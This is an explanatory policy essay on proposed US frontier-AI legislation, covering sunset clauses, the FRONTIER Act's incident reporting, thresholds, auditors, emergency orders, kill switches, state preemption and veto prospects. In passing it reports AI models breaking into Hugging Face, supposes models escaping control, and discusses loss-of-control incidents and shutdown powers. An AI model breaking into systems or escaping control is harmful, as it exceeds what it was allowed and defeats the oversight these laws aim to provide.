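Legislators who fear both delay and bad drafting could pass an imperfect law now and repair it later. In the timing example, a hasty rule was worth 60, a well-designed one 100, and waiting caused harm worth 10. Suppose that legislators who pass the hasty rule have a 50% chance of later correcting it to 100. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, and waiting is better only if:

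*100p − 10 > 80*

Waiting for the better rule now makes sense only if that rule has more than a 90% chance of passing, up from 70%. If the chance of correction were above 75%, acting now would be better even if the later rule were certain to pass. The example slightly overstates the value of the hasty rule because it ignores the years before the correction. A bigger uncertainty is whether Congress would correct the rule at all. It could lose interest, and companies used to a weak rule could lobby to keep it.

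### How often do legislators revise temporary laws?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It forces them to look at the law again, and it can also win votes, because a legislator with doubts may be willing to try a law for three years but not to make it permanent. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied the US Congress of 2007–2008 and found that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass.

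Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 16 of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress added some safeguards, made 14 of the 16 permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two. One of those two became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Few people knew this until Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power came up for renewal. The deadline led to a major correction only after legislators and the public had new information, which is a good argument for combining sunset clauses with reporting duties.

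States have tried sunsets on a larger scale. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 of them passed laws that would end agencies unless legislators renewed them. A survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen had repealed or suspended the system by 1990. Reviewing an agency takes a lot of time and wins few votes. None of this evidence gives a general rate of correction, and the 50% in the example may be optimistic.

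Congress can also let a useful law expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a fight over government funding. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only briefly.

Suppose a corrected rule is worth 100, an uncorrected one 60, and a lapsed one nothing. Suppose also that without a sunset clause, the hasty rule has a 20% chance of correction and otherwise stays in force unchanged. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. If a sunset clause raises the chance of correction to 50% but creates a 20% chance that the rule lapses, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 68, so the clause brings no net benefit. In this example, each percentage point of lapse risk cancels out a 1.5-point increase in the chance of correction.

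A sunset clause also changes who benefits from gridlock. Critics of a permanent law need a majority in both houses and the president's signature to change it. When a law is about to expire, its supporters need the same to keep it, and a hostile president can end it by vetoing the renewal. People who want AI rules therefore have reason to be wary of a sunset on developers' duties but to welcome one on the preemption of state laws.

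### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would limit preemption to three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary lists no end date for developers' duties, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire too. If only preemption expired, companies would have to bargain for its renewal while still obeying federal rules, whereas they could wait for the duties to end if those expired too.

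Trahan, the compromise's Democratic author, lost support over it. Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) that Massachusetts progressives objected to her plan. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that House Democratic leaders on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

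A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, argued in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

By then the three-year limit was no longer in the main bill. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no sunset clause for either the duties or the preemption.

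They had split up the draft partly for speed. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. If it had an 80% chance of clearing each one, it would have had only about a 17% chance of clearing all eight. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

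The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were open about its flaws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, calling the bill "not perfect" and "only the first step." The drafting looks hurried, with several clauses referring to lettered subsections in a list of definitions that uses numbers. Someone should have caught the error, though a court would surely work out what Congress meant.

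### Reports first

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had happened, compared with 15 days in the June draft.

The bill's definition of an incident includes loss of control over a model and unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. That would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, which the state laws arguably miss. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether the breach qualifies. The bill also copies SB 53's requirement that large developers regularly summarize the risks from models they use internally.

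Reporting is politically attractive because it places little burden on developers and lets legislators show that they have acted. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's industry readers that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. But the White House told Utah legislators in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which mainly required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill failed in the state senate. This was before Mythos, and the White House might be more tolerant now.

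Reports are useful only if someone can read and act on them. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a new under secretary of commerce, but it sets no budget for the office, and its registration fees may cover only the cost of registration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the center's current budget. Congress would get its first annual summary of incidents by January 2028, but with companies' names removed, so legislators might learn that five models had escaped but not that four belonged to one company.

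Without waiting for a law, House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies can decline, but the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

### Thresholds that can only go up

Legislators can also let an agency update a statute's technical details. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the most duties on "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. About five companies are in this top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

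The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This is a serious weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in two years, and its developer would no longer be covered. The bill would require officials to consider such efficiency gains, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, but would not let them lower it.

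The one-way rule makes political sense. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for covering only the "handful of companies" at the frontier. Because the threshold can't fall, he can promise start-ups that no future official will extend the bill to them. SB 53 had included a similar power to extend coverage, but Scott Wiener dropped it after opponents objected. As a compromise, Congress could let officials lower the threshold, but never below 10²⁵ and only with a year's notice to companies.

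### Can outside auditors keep rules up to date?

An auditor can change its tests much faster than Congress can change a law. The FRONTIER Act would require all "large" developers to hire a compliance auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this approach the bill's main advantage because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

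The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

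The FRONTIER Act uses some of these ideas. It makes verifiers show they are independent of the industry, lets the government revoke their licenses, and lets officials order a second assessment to check the first. But it doesn't assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund. The risk from an AI model is also harder to measure than smoke, so a second assessment would less often prove a verifier wrong. And with only about five companies to work for, a verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of its business.

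The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters they failed to foresee. Few organizations might be willing to do the work without that protection, but it would leave the threat of losing their license as almost the only thing keeping verifiers careful.

### Emergency orders and kill switches

Audits and reports are slow, so the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding.

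Suppose the secretary suspends Alder's model on 1 March. Alder has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Until there is a final order, Alder can bring only constitutional claims to court. If the secretary is wrong, Alder could lose sales for a long time, though it is much better protected than Anthropic was under the June export ban.

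The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans. Officials could still justify a ban on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy, so courts would have to decide what the real reason was.

A secretary who wanted to help a favored company could also choose not to issue an order. Verifiers would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary wouldn't have to act on it. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, but a company earning $100 million a week takes in about $14 million a day. The possible ten-year prison sentence for deliberate violations is probably a stronger deterrent.

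Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Lieu's bill would complement the FRONTIER Act, because an order to stop a model has little effect if its developer can't stop it. Neither bill would help much once people had copied a model's weights.

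The two bills would also need coordination. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate other emergency powers over frontier models unless the law creating them expressly mentions the Act's procedure. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, a developer could challenge a kill-switch order in court during an emergency.

### The gap between state and federal rules

The July bill's preemption would start as soon as it became law, while most of its duties would start later.

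| Time after enactment | What would change |
|---|---|
| At once | States could no longer impose or enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| 180 days | Deadline for federal rules on safety frameworks and verifiers' licenses, and for opening the incident-reporting channel |
| 1 year | Large developers must have a published safety framework and a compliance auditor |
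| 1 year after the first suitable verifier is licensed | Very large developers must have a licensed verifier |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, though a court might decide that the word "new" spares state laws already in force. If courts followed the summary, developers could go for up to a year without a binding duty to publish a safety framework, which California already requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June about removing state laws before federal testing methods and certified assessors existed. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, an institute that studies AI auditing supported the July bill but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements were ready.

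Preemption also changes the timing example. Suppose existing state laws are worth 30, and a hasty federal rule worth 60 would replace them. If Congress waits, the state laws stay in force unless the better rule passes. Waiting is then better if 100p + 30(1 − p) − 10 > 60, so the better rule needs only about a 57% chance of passing instead of 70%. A hasty federal law has to be better than the state laws it displaces, and it is harder to correct if states can't experiment with improvements.

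Trahan seems to have accepted this argument. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

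Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incident reports, so the 72-hour federal limit would replace its deadline. But if a state required faster reports from fewer companies, the decision would depend on whether a court compared each provision or the whole law. Industry would again have to follow several sets of rules, which it had hoped to avoid.

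### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei's plan for federal legislation goes further than the FRONTIER Act. It would require a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one, as well as risk assessments and outside testing. It would also place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training.

The wait would create a regular opportunity to find mistakes. Embedded evaluators could study a model before it could help speed up work on its successors, and officials could lengthen or shorten later waits based on the evaluators' findings. A developer can accept the wait more easily if its American competitors have to wait too, which is one reason for Amodei to want a law.

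Defining "much stronger" would be hard. If the wait applied to any model that improved on the last one by ten points on some index, a developer could avoid it by releasing two models in a row that each improved by six points. Legislators could measure improvement from the last model that completed a wait, but developers could still choose which skills to show the testers. The plan would also need many more skilled evaluators than the government has. Anthropic is already trying shorter waits and embedded evaluators on itself, so it would find the rules easier to follow than a company that had tried neither.

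### Could the industry regulate itself, as brokers do?

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis tried to persuade the White House to support an industry-funded body that would set AI safety standards. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Hindustan Times reports that many AI executives liked the idea, but that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk stalled it, fearing that a few rivals would control the body. Trump's refusal to support it frustrated some of his own staff.

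FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees. A similar body for AI could hire engineers at industry salaries and update its standards without waiting for Congress. Politicians could also take credit for a regulator that cost taxpayers nothing.

But FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI version created by executive order could set standards, but any company that disliked them could leave. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory, so the proposal would save less time than it first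 appears to.

FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied its disciplinary data from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and many who lost their jobs for misconduct soon found work at other firms. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob later found that brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to delete complaints from their public records were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

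These studies don't show what brokers would have done without FINRA, and government regulators miss plenty of misconduct too. FINRA also deserves credit for publishing the data researchers used to criticize it. An AI regulator that kept its findings secret, as happens under the federal review framework, would be harder to correct.

The bigger difference is that FINRA has many more members, so it can punish one brokerage without losing much of its income. If six AI developers paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, each would provide about 17% of it and could damage the regulator by leaving. Compulsory fees and a government agency with the final say would solve part of the problem.

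### The case for a light touch

Many opponents of binding rules think that people who plan to correct the rules later underestimate the harm a bad rule can do in the meantime. A small developer has to hire lawyers to comply with a rule even if Congress changes it two years later, and a company may never revive a product it abandoned because of the rule. Temporary rules can also add uncertainty, because investors don't know what will replace them.

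David Sacks argued in September that existing product-liability and fraud laws were largely sufficient for AI, Hindustan Times reported. An advantage of liability is that courts can adapt it to each new case without a threshold or an agency, but it works badly for the largest disasters. If a model causes $500 billion of damage and its developer has $100 billion, the victims can't collect the other $400 billion, and the developer had too little reason to prevent the damage. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their systems do things that would be illegal for a person, so supporters of regulation also see a use for liability.

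The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is weak evidence against frontier rules, which apply to only a few companies and don't stop anyone from using AI.

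In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the president's veto as a chance for compromise. Democrats can't pass heavy rules without Trump's consent, so they may settle for light ones that deal with the main dangers. This is a reasonable prediction about bargaining, though a president who wants fewer rules could also veto the compromise. Whether the compromise would be good policy depends on how serious the dangers are.

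### What a veto would mean

Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republican votes for most bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With every member present and every Democrat in favor, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Trump said in September that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". He might still sign an oversight bill if it also preempted state AI laws, which his administration has wanted to do since 2025.

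| Proposal | Prospects with Trump |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The likeliest to get his signature, since it would replace state laws with one national standard |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Harder for him to accept, since stricter state laws would survive |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Uncertain; it would give his own officials a new power but bind companies |
| CLAIM Act | Uncertain; it would add lawsuits without displacing state laws |
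| Amodei's plan | Probably a veto, unless he drops his objection to slowing AI down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Almost certainly a veto |
| FINRA-style regulator | He has already declined to create one by order, and compulsory membership would need his signature or an override |

By keeping stricter state laws, Trahan's rewrite would make a flawed federal rule easier to correct, but it would also remove the part of the bill that Trump and many Republicans want most. A three-year limit on preemption, as in the June draft, might be a better compromise if state laws also stayed in force until the federal duties began. If such a law passed in early 2027, the preemption would expire in early 2030, after Trump had left office.

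Sponsors could also attach an AI bill to one that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal legal protections for internet companies, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. But members would have little time to examine a complicated AI law attached to a thousand-page defense bill, so later correction would be even more important.

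The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are short of time. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January, they will have to introduce it again.
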